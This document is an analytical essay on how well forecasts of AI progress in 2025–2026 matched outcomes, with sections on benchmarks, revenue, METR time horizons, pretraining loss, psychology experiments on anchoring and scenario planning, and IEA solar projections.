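The survey also allows a rough test of whether the forecasters' ranges were too narrow. Some of them gave an 80% interval, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the result, but on revenue only 58% did. Each question had just one outcome, so this is weaker evidence than the number of respondents suggests. Still, the people most inclined to extrapolate benchmark scores gave wide enough ranges for those scores, but gave ranges that were too narrow for revenue, where they had little to extrapolate.

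### Todd's scoring

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts by several groups with what happened. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

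Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The companies reached $100 billion by July.

Superforecasters' earlier forecasts about AI were poor too. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters on average gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold standard in July 2025. Epoch AI also mentions a study in which superforecasters and biologists drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biological work. Superforecasters are good at recognizing that most dramatic events don't happen, and that habit probably made their AI forecasts too low.

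Todd, a writer on AI and careers, was more bullish than most but made the same mistake. In March 2025 he published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026. By his own count, about three were on track and three or four were too low. That August he joined the institute's expert panel and formally forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. His forecast was even lower than that of the AI Digest's respondents, who had expected 40% by the end of 2025.

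He gives two reasons. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow rates. He also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain, but on the kind of curve these scores follow, going from 10% to 20% is about as big a step as going from 2% to 4%.

Almost nobody foresaw what AI would do in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.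 He had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those on FrontierMath, and coming up with new ideas, and no chart showed the size of that gap.

### Which forecasts to count

Todd's scoring depends on which forecasts he included. Some come from an article he revisited because he had written it. Others come from the expert panel, whose organisers put the same questions to several groups. The panel questions are the better evidence, especially for comparing superforecasters with experts, because the organisers set them before anyone knew the answers. But Todd discusses only a few of them, and he groups company leaders' statements together without a fixed list.

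The timing also favours Todd's conclusion. He scored the forecasts in October, although many ran to the end of 2026. A forecast of $90 billion in revenue by December has already failed if revenue reaches $100 billion in July, but nobody can be sure that a forecast is too high until December. Todd's own median for leading companies' revenue, $225 billion, may turn out to be too high. The misses are also not independent, because the same few models pushed results above the forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue.

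AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression because it selects different forecasts, the "loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026, the site had judged five of its 11 predictions, and only one of those, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The other four all overestimated AI progress, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's view that it would soon replace radiologists. People make loud predictions because they expect something dramatic, so a list of them will contain many overestimates. The site also counts each prediction as either right or wrong, whereas Todd considers how late the event was.

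The forecasts in *AI 2027* are less vulnerable to this problem, because the scenario was specific and its authors graded it as a whole. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic at about $65 billion.

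These records support a narrower claim than the one in Todd's title. Most forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and revenue, by a lot in 2026, while a few prominent people overestimated how quickly AI would replace workers.

### Lines drawn in 2025

Forecasters who extrapolated the trend could still have chosen the wrong trend line. In April 2025, a forecaster could have started from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes and assumed it would double every seven months, as in METR's long-run trend, or every four months, the faster rate of 2024.

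| Forecast made in April 2025 | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No further progress | 1.8 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 4.9 hours | 12 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 10 hours | 49 hours |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours | About a work week (40 hours) |

The faster line did very well, given the uncertainty in METR's measurements and the changes to its tasks. The slower line was too low by a factor of more than three by November 2026, but it was much closer than a forecast of no further progress would have been. Most of the expert panel did not follow the faster line. They expected the horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April.

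Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) describes a University of Pennsylvania preprint which argued that METR's exponential trend was really an S-curve about to level off. OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend on the same day, and the foundation considers the preprint debunked. Those two releases couldn't rule out a plateau a few months later, but METR's November results do. The trend may still prove to be an S-curve, since the preprint may have been wrong only about when it would level off.

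FrontierMath shows how much the choice of starting point matters. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025, when the score was 40.7%, wanted to predict the score for the end of September 2026. The forecaster could draw a straight line through the percentages or through the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-curve in percentages, so it never predicts a score above 100%, and it fits Todd's point about unequal steps.

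| Where the line starts | Straight line in percentages | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, November 2024 | 66% | 87% |
| 24% (o3), December 2024 | 53% | 55% |

The result was 94%, so all four lines were too low, though any of them would have been closer than 32%. The most accurate line depends on including o3 in the trend, and a cautious forecaster might well have left o3 out because it looked like an outlier at the time.

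### Claude Mythos, seven months early

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and fits a line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line at exploiting software flaws, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

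Other tests suggest the improvement is real. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, with the clearest gains on simulated multi-step attacks.

The case for a jump in AI's ability to find software flaws is weaker. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so people were also looking much harder. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned.

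The exploit results look more like a small jump than a change in slope. One model was well above the trend line, and its successor, Claude Mythos 5, was only modestly better two months later. The jump was equivalent to about seven months of progress, whereas a discontinuity requires many years' worth. GPT-5.5 was also somewhat ahead of the trend, which would fit a steeper slope, but two or three models are too few to establish one.

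Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fit the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models. He thinks the break was that companies could make models larger again. If he is right, a forecaster who tracked model size as well as scores might have expected something like Mythos, though outsiders rarely know the size of an unreleased model.

How far a model is ahead of trend also depends on when the trend line starts. Todd asks in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Mythos departs even from the faster trend that began in 2024. Epoch AI's cyber trend line starts in 2025, so it already includes the faster pace. Mythos would have been further ahead of an older, slower trend.

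### A sevenfold change in loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss, the measure behind its proposed limits, departed more sharply from its earlier trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

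On this fit, the departure is a change of slope. By late November, the new line had fallen by about 0.12, while extending the old line from February would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02. At the old rate, a fall of 0.12 would have taken more than five years.

It is less clear whether the new slope will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If gw is right, OpenAI was catching up, and the line should flatten once the company has used its backlog of ideas and computing power. The older data fit this account. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Much of the ratio of seven therefore comes from unusually slow progress before the break.

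Measurement could exaggerate the ratio further. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a vocabulary that packs more text into each token, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its figures understate how much its models improved in 2024, and the old line is too flat. The vocabulary change can't explain a drop in 2026, though. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that it tested its models on a small amount of text.

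Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same data plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help to show what caused the break. If loss fell smoothly as computing power rose, the break came from a sudden increase in inputs, and DeepMind's assumption that progress is continuous in its inputs would still hold. If the new chart also showed a break, that would point to better methods.

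Even a perfect forecast of loss would have left people surprised by what the models could do. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Loss could therefore decline smoothly while AI suddenly became able to solve open problems in mathematics.

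Trends had changed slope before, at different times for different companies. Besides the 2024 acceleration in its own capability index, Epoch AI reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, which it dates to October 2024. It found no acceleration in a fourth measure, an index based on tests that give models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running comment thread, offered an explanation after METR's assessment of Anthropic came out. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once. Anthropic may therefore have benefited late from the same training methods, rather than from AI that was speeding up its own development. The two explanations fit the past about equally well but imply different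 futures. A late adoption of known methods gives one lasting bend, while AI that improves AI should keep bending the curve.

### Thirty-eight older trends

AI Impacts, a small research group, looked for jumps in the history of other technologies in its *Discontinuous Progress Investigation*, mostly published by 2020. It collected suggestions of inventions that might have broken a trend, then searched for records to check them. It compiled 38 trends, including building height, ship size, bridge span and the time needed to send a message across the Atlantic.

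For each quantity, the team fitted a line or an exponential curve to the earlier records, then measured how many years ahead of that curve each new record was. If a quantity had been doubling every D years, and a new record was k times what the curve predicted, the jump equaled D × log₂(k) years of progress. The team counted a jump of more than ten years as a discontinuity and one of more than 100 years as a large discontinuity. It also marked which cases had an earlier trend clear enough to trust.

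Ten events produced large jumps ahead of a clear trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, cut the time for a short message from more than a week by ship to less than a day, though the cable failed within weeks. The first nuclear weapons advanced explosive power per kilogram by the equivalent of several thousand years of earlier progress. About a third of the 38 trends contained at least one such large jump, and about half contained a discontinuity of any size.

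A planner can't use that third as the chance that an AI trend will jump. People had suggested many of the technologies because they seemed to have jumped, so the sample contains too many that did. AI Impacts treated the figure as an upper bound at best. Some trends also overlap, so the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a jump in the speed of both passenger travel and military transport. The trends also cover very different lengths of time, from decades to millennia. AI Impacts calculated a yearly rate too, about one large jump per trend every thousand years, but the way it picked the trends also affects that number.

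Another problem with applying the method to AI is that it measures jumps in years of past progress, which makes large jumps look small when the trend is fast. A record 32 times above the curve is a 100-year jump in a field that doubles every 20 years, but only a 20-month jump for AI time horizons that double every four months. A ten-year jump in those time horizons would require a rise of about a billionfold, so AI could surprise everyone repeatedly without producing a discontinuity by this measure. For someone deciding when safeguards must be ready, it is more useful to know how many months have been lost than how many years of past progress a jump represents.

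The departures from trend in 2026 were far smaller than those ten large jumps. Mythos was seven months ahead of its trend, and the fall in loss since February, spread over several models, equalled about five years of decline at the old rate. The forecasters who came closest in these two years generally took a measured series and extended its most recent slope. Forecasts that assumed a return to the older, slower rate were too low, and for revenue, even extending past growth gave forecasts that were too low. Nothing in the series indicated that AI would get the results it did on open problems in mathematics.

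The accuracy of people's forecasts is separate from the range of futures they plan for. A respondent who predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% was right, but may have made no plans for 20% or 90%. Someone who believed Sam Altman's failed prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 may have started thinking about agents a year before it was necessary.

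## Experiments on forecasts, scenarios and judgment

The scored forecasts show who was right about AI progress in 2025 and 2026, but not what those people would have expected without seeing a trend line. Psychologists and management researchers have run experiments on such questions since the 1970s, mostly with students. Their results bear on the critics' claim that forecasts shape what planners imagine, and on what people assume about growth without a forecast.

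### Anchoring

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for people who saw 65. The "anchoring index" is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the numbers on the wheel, in this case 20/55, or 36%. It would be zero if people ignored the number and 100% if they repeated it as their estimate.

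Later researchers have confirmed the effect many times. In 2014, the Many Labs project published results from four anchoring questions that it had put to more than 6,000 people in 36 groups. Average answers after high and low anchors differed by roughly 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. But people had some reason to move towards these anchors. For example, some were correctly told that Chicago had more than 200,000 inhabitants, and others that it had fewer than 5 million. A trend forecast also gives information about the answer, so a planner who moves towards one may simply be learning from it.

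Experience doesn't protect people much from anchoring. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, value a real house. The agents all received the same information except for the listing price, which ranged from $65,900 to $83,900. Those who saw the lowest price valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw the highest at $75,190. The gap between these valuations was 41% of the gap between the listing prices, not far below the 48% for business students who did the same task. Few agents said they had relied on the listing price, so a strategist's assurance that a chart had no influence would be weak evidence.

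Company planners often receive a forecast before making their own. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust computer-generated forecasts. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it, and staff who raised a forecast were often too optimistic. These planners resemble strategists more than student participants do, and they didn't treat the computer's forecast as fixed. But nobody forecast the same products without seeing that forecast, so the study can't show how much it influenced them.

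An anchor moves the centre of people's estimates, but critics of AI charts worry more about the range around it. Even without a chart, people give ranges that are much too narrow. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, report that the ranges people are 90% sure of contain the right answer less than half the time. Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring caused this too, because people start from one value and don't move far enough from it. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, asked people for 50% and 90% ranges and found support for this explanation.

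However, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that people who gave a low, a middle and a high estimate were less overconfident than people who gave only a range. This suggests that a central estimate doesn't always draw the ends of the range towards it. It may matter that the participants came up with the middle estimate themselves.

Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, showed 350 MBA students data series that varied in trend and randomness, then compared their forecasts with those from simple regression. The students' ranges depended heavily on the trend, but not enough on how much the data varied around it. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, explain that the students seem to have set the ends of their ranges by imagining the most extreme slopes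 the line might follow. A strategist who did this with an AI chart would allow for a change of slope, but might leave out a sudden break in the trend.

### Growth that people underestimate

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed in 1975 that people greatly underestimate exponential growth. A typical series in this research is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with each number about 2.7 times the last. Five steps later, the series reaches about 22,000.

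In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers summarise the 1975 result as a formula. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people extend it by a factor of about e^(βb), where β is typically below 0.2. They correctly multiply by the same factor each time, but the factor is far too small. In the example, b is 1, so the true factor is 2.72. Someone with a β of 0.2 would use 1.22 and arrive at about 400 instead of 22,000.

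The same error would matter a great deal for AI. A time horizon of 12 hours that doubles every four months reaches 768 hours after two years, but a person with a β of 0.2 would expect about 28 hours. If officials make this mistake, a trend chart can help them consider futures they would otherwise overlook, as defenders of trend extrapolation argue.

More data does not fix the problem. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students at Leiden University three, five or seven numbers from the same rising curve, with 20 seconds for each problem. When the curve should have continued to about 8,100, the equations fitted to their answers give these results:

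| Numbers shown | Typical answer | Share of the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 780 | 10% |
| 5 | 440 | 5% |
| 7 | 320 | 4% |

The students probably looked at the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when there are more numbers. Those who saw only three numbers were more willing to give a large answer, but no group was sensitive to the rate of growth. A table of AI scores that includes every new model could therefore make progress seem slower to someone who reads down the column.

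Presenting exponential growth differently can reduce people's errors in judging it. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people judge a shrinking series more accurately than a growing one. An analyst might therefore chart the falling cost of a fixed task instead of the rising length of tasks that AI can complete. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) found a much smaller bias when growth was described by its doubling time, which is how METR describes growth in task length.

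METR's straight line on a logarithmic axis should also help readers extend the trend. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found that 521 people could extend linear trends accurately and with little bias. But readers also have to understand the axis. Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans charts of COVID-19 deaths in 2020. About 84% of those who saw a linear axis answered a basic question about the chart correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw a logarithmic one.

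Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public working quickly. A strategist with a calculator, or with a chart that already extends the trend, doesn't need to rely on intuition. The experiments also left out the hardest question about AI, which is whether growth will continue, because Wagenaar and Timmers told students to assume that it "goes on uninhibited". Strategists still have to answer that question even if a chart corrects their arithmetic.

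### Scenarios and confidence

Scenario planners often say that considering several futures makes people less overconfident. *Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993) found support for this, but *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) found that scenarios made people more confident. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found no overall change. Goodwin and colleagues also found no overall change when they measured how much variation people expected.

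| Study | Participants | Compared with | Measure | Effect of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students | Their own earlier answers | Width of range | Wider |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | 186 psychology students | People with no scenario | Confidence in forecast | Higher |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts | Their own earlier answers | Confidence in advice | 0.811 before, 0.814 after |
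| Goodwin and colleagues | 68 business students | People with no scenario | Variation implied by answers | No significant change |

The studies conflict partly because some measured how uncertain people thought a quantity was, while others measured how confident people were in their forecasts. A planner might give a very wide range for the time horizon in 2028, from a day to a year, and still feel sure about it. Kuhn and Sniezek measured both. Reading any scenario raised people's confidence in their forecasts, and two conflicting scenarios raised it at least as much as one did, but people's sense of how uncertain the quantity was varied with the number and type of scenarios. Scenarios could therefore widen people's ranges, as Schoemaker found, and also make people more confident.

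Phadnis and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges because they had thought about the question for longer. Schoemaker's students also chose topics they knew, such as a company's profit margin or market share, while Kuhn and Sniezek's students forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead. People who know little about a subject may learn more from a story about it and so feel more confident.

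Goodwin and colleagues tested what happens when people receive a chart and scenarios together, which is how many officials encounter AI forecasts. The participants, who were taking a forecasting course, saw 20 weeks of demand for each of six phones and tablets. About a third saw only the charts. The others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic story about each product. Demand varied randomly around 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

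The students who read stories made worse forecasts. Their average error was about 24 units, compared with 17 for those who saw only the charts and 11 for a forecasting program. The stories didn't make them expect more variation. Across all groups, 402 of 408 judgments implied too little variation.

The students seem to have believed whichever story matched the latest movement in the chart and dismissed the other. A final value 10 units above average raised a student's forecast by about 11 units without stories and by about 15 with them. The students still rated the stories' usefulness above 4 out of 5, so planners' opinion of a scenario exercise is poor evidence that it improved their judgment.

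Similarly, an official with one fast and one slow scenario might take an unexpectedly capable model as proof of the fast one and forget the other. This reaction is always a mistake with random data, but AI scores have a real trend, so it might have helped forecasters in 2025 and 2026.

Other experiments with charts and stories mostly had similar results. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013) gave people past data and a model's forecast, along with a best-case story, a worst-case story, both or neither. According to Goodwin and colleagues, the stories made people more confident in the ranges they gave. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) found that reading a second, opposite scenario made people's forecasts for the original one more extreme and made people more confident in them. This suggests that the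 "race" and "slowdown" endings of *AI 2027* could each make the other seem more extreme.

In all these experiments, participants read stories that someone else had written. Goodwin and colleagues note that some researchers have reduced overconfidence by having people invent their own scenarios, and they suggest giving the optimistic and pessimistic cases to separate groups. Government workshops are often closer to these methods than to handing out two paragraphs, so the experiments may underestimate what a good workshop can do.

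### What planners choose

Phadnis and colleagues studied people who resemble strategists more closely than these students do. They held day-long workshops at American transport agencies and a port, which invited people who knew the region, including company owners, transport executives and government planners. The participants knew that the agency would use their views in its plans for the next 30 years.

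In one workshop, 71% of experts' judgments about investments changed after each expert had worked with a single scenario. Among changed judgments about investments that were useful in the assigned scenario, 63% became more favourable, compared with 47% across all investments. Among those about investments that were wasteful in that scenario, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Working with one scenario can therefore make experts favour investments that suit it. This is the best reason to worry about officials who read only one AI scenario, such as *AI 2027*, although experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgments.

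The experts then compared all the scenarios. In a third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose investment strategies for 13 types of infrastructure before and after the exercise. The share of choices for the least flexible option, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. The share for the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%.

This is a substantial shift, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. There was no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. The statistical test treated 351 choices as independent even though they came from 27 people. The experts had also spent the day in discussions, and the questionnaire pointed out which options were flexible, so some experts may have given the answer they thought was expected.

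*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants recommended a policy for managing a fishery, using software that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. It also seems to have paid more attention to the worst futures.

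This is the critics' best experimental evidence. It also shows why counting the futures people describe is not enough, since the format changed what people prepared for without much changing how they explored their options. But a robust choice isn't always the better one. If a forecast is well calibrated and the worst case is mild, a less robust policy can be sensible. Severe AI risks would make the robust choice easier to defend.

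Scenario work can also change how people make decisions. In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016) found that participants in four companies tended to shift towards more intuitive styles afterwards. That may help when planners have little data, but they would do better to calculate how far an exponential trend will go in three years.

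### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) followed 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Some took part in scenario exercises, including one on the future of Canada, in which they considered how outcomes such as Quebec's secession could come about. They then gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than one, because they found each story plausible and raised its probability without lowering the others enough.

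The scenario exercise made forecasts less accurate among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and are usually better forecasters. They took each story more seriously than the hedgehogs, who explain events with one big idea, and so gave too much weight to dramatic changes, most of which didn't happen. Tetlock later came to favour combining scenarios with forecasts.

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains how this can happen. As *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* describes the theory, people judge the probability of descriptions of events, not of the events. Each description A has a support value s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it feels. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). The description "AI progress stalls" may bring only a few reasons to mind, while "a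 war cuts off the supply of chips" brings to mind reasons of its own.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 25% chance that AI progress will stall by the end of 2028. A colleague then splits the stall into three scenarios, in which the main cause is a war over chips, a government halt or a collapse in investment. The official rates them 20%, 14% and 16% likely, which adds up to 50%, twice the original estimate. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any set of scenarios.

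| Outcome by the end of 2028 | Original estimate | After splitting the stall | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 25% | 20% + 14% + 16% = 50% | 40% |
| Progress continues | 45% | 45% | 36% |
| Progress speeds up | 30% | 30% | 24% |
| Total | 100% | 125% | 100% |

Forcing the total back to 100% makes the estimates coherent, but the official now rates the stall as the most likely outcome despite learning nothing new about chips, governments or investors. The number of scenarios planners write about each outcome can therefore affect how likely it seems. An official who judged each of the five British scenarios of 2026 separately might underestimate the chance of take-off, because only one of them describes it.

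Adding detail to a story can have a similar effect, even on professional forecasters. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimates were 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension. Schoemaker thinks scenarios work partly by using this error, the conjunction fallacy, to offset overconfidence. However, the two errors may not be the same size.

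People also make the reverse mistake of giving too little weight to possibilities that a diagram leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. One group saw six named causes and a category for "all other problems", and attributed 7.8% of failures to that category. Another group saw the diagram without three of the named causes, to which the first group had attributed 39% of failures. The second group should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems", but it attributed only 14%. Experienced mechanics also largely overlooked what was missing.

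This supports the critics' fear that planners forget the futures a chart doesn't show, but the same fear applies just as much to futures that a set of scenarios leaves out. Readers of the British scenarios probably gave a political stop to AI development less weight than they would have if the scenarios had included it. A longer list of futures would help, but the splitting example shows that planners can't trust the probabilities people give to each one.

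### 2047 or 2116

The wording of a question can also change forecasts by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour.

Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the extra time the economy would need to deploy the machines. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and defined full automation as the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Jobs are made of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The organisers randomly assigned each respondent one version, so the difference must come mostly from the questions, not from who answered them.

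The order of the questions may explain some of it. Before answering about labour, people considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, which could have reminded them of difficulties that "every task" did not bring to mind. Estimates for the same milestone also differed by 10 to 15 years depending on whether people were asked for the year in which it would reach a given probability or for its probability by a given year.

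Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date by which machines could do every task also moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The respondents were specialists in the technology, though few of them plan strategy for a living. Officials are unlikely to give more consistent dates than they did.

Someone who briefs a minister with only one of the two medians is choosing an anchor. If the anchoring index were 41%, as it was for the Tucson estate agents, ministers who saw 2116 would give dates about 28 years later than ministers who saw 2047. Nobody knows whether the index would be the same for AI, but the example shows that an expert survey can make officials complacent as easily as a trend chart can alarm them.

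### A test with AI planners

These experiments used house prices, pollution, phones, roads and a fishery, so applying them to AI strategists requires some guesswork. A direct test would randomly assign officials to see METR's chart, a set of scenarios, both or neither. The officials would first list the futures they think a plan should cover, because asking them for probabilities might suggest outcomes. They would then assign probabilities, including one for "anything else", and divide a budget among responses. Together, the list, probabilities and budget would cover all three senses of narrowing.

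The test would need about 250 participants in each of its four groups, or 1,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a future between two groups. This assumes that officials without a chart list five futures on average, with a standard deviation of two. Phadnis and colleagues' workshop on flexibility had 27 experts. If researchers split that many people into two groups, they could reliably detect only a difference of about two futures or more. They might find enough officials on training courses, even if they could not find enough among people who already write AI strategy.

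Researchers should also ask the same questions again a few months later. Phadnis and colleagues tested their experts on the day of the workshop, but an official may write a strategy six months after seeing a chart.

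## Solar power, where the trend went further than the scenarios

Even a well-run experiment on AI planners would take years to show whose range of futures included the one that happened. In energy, past forecasts can already be compared with outcomes. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments, has published long-term scenarios in its *World Energy Outlook* since 1993, and other researchers have extrapolated trends in the same quantities. For solar power, the extrapolated trend came closer to what happened than the scenarios did, although critics of trend extrapolation usually assume that scenarios cover more futures than a fitted curve does.

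### Flat lines from a rising start

The world had 39 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2010, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV could increase six-fold by 2030*. One GW is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. That year the IEA projected 180 GW by 2024, but the world reached that level in January 2015, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* quotes another IEA projection of 294 GW for 2030. The world passed that level around the end of 2016.

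Later editions started from the new, higher rate of building but assumed it would stop rising. In 2015 the IEA projected that the world would add 144 GW of renewables of all kinds each year through 2040, after adding 130 GW in 2014. pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth* (2015) called this an odd assumption. The world added 153 GW in 2015 and almost 165 GW in 2016. For solar alone, ScienceAlert describes a projection from early 2016 of 50 GW a year, levelling out and then declining. Solar additions in 2016 were 74 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA*, a summary of the agency's own figures. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the agency's 2018 baseline scenario had yearly solar additions falling to 90 GW by 2035. Actual additions reached 593 GW in 2024.

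A simple extrapolation would also have been wrong, but by less. Total capacity grew about 41% a year between 2010 and 2015. If yearly additions had grown at that rate from 74 GW in 2016, they would have reached about 1,170 GW in 2024, twice the actual figure. If they had stayed at 74 GW, they would have been an eighth of the actual figure. A planner who considered both projections would have had a range that included the actual outcome.

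### Policies held still

The IEA says that people who compare these numbers with events misunderstand them. In the frequently asked questions for its *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), it says that none of its scenarios is a forecast. Its Stated Policies Scenario includes the policies that governments have announced and backed with detailed measures. The agency expects governments to change those policies but does not guess how. The projections are therefore forecasts conditional on governments doing nothing new, which almost never happens.

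This is a fair defence of some of the misses. The IEA points out that China raised its 2020 solar target from 1.8 GW, set in 2008, to 105 GW, set in 2016. A scenario from 2010 could not be expected to include a target set six years later.

But the agency also publishes five-year outlooks for renewables, which it calls forecasts, and these also showed no growth in annual additions. After the world added a record 153 GW in 2015, the agency forecast 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018, according to Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed*.

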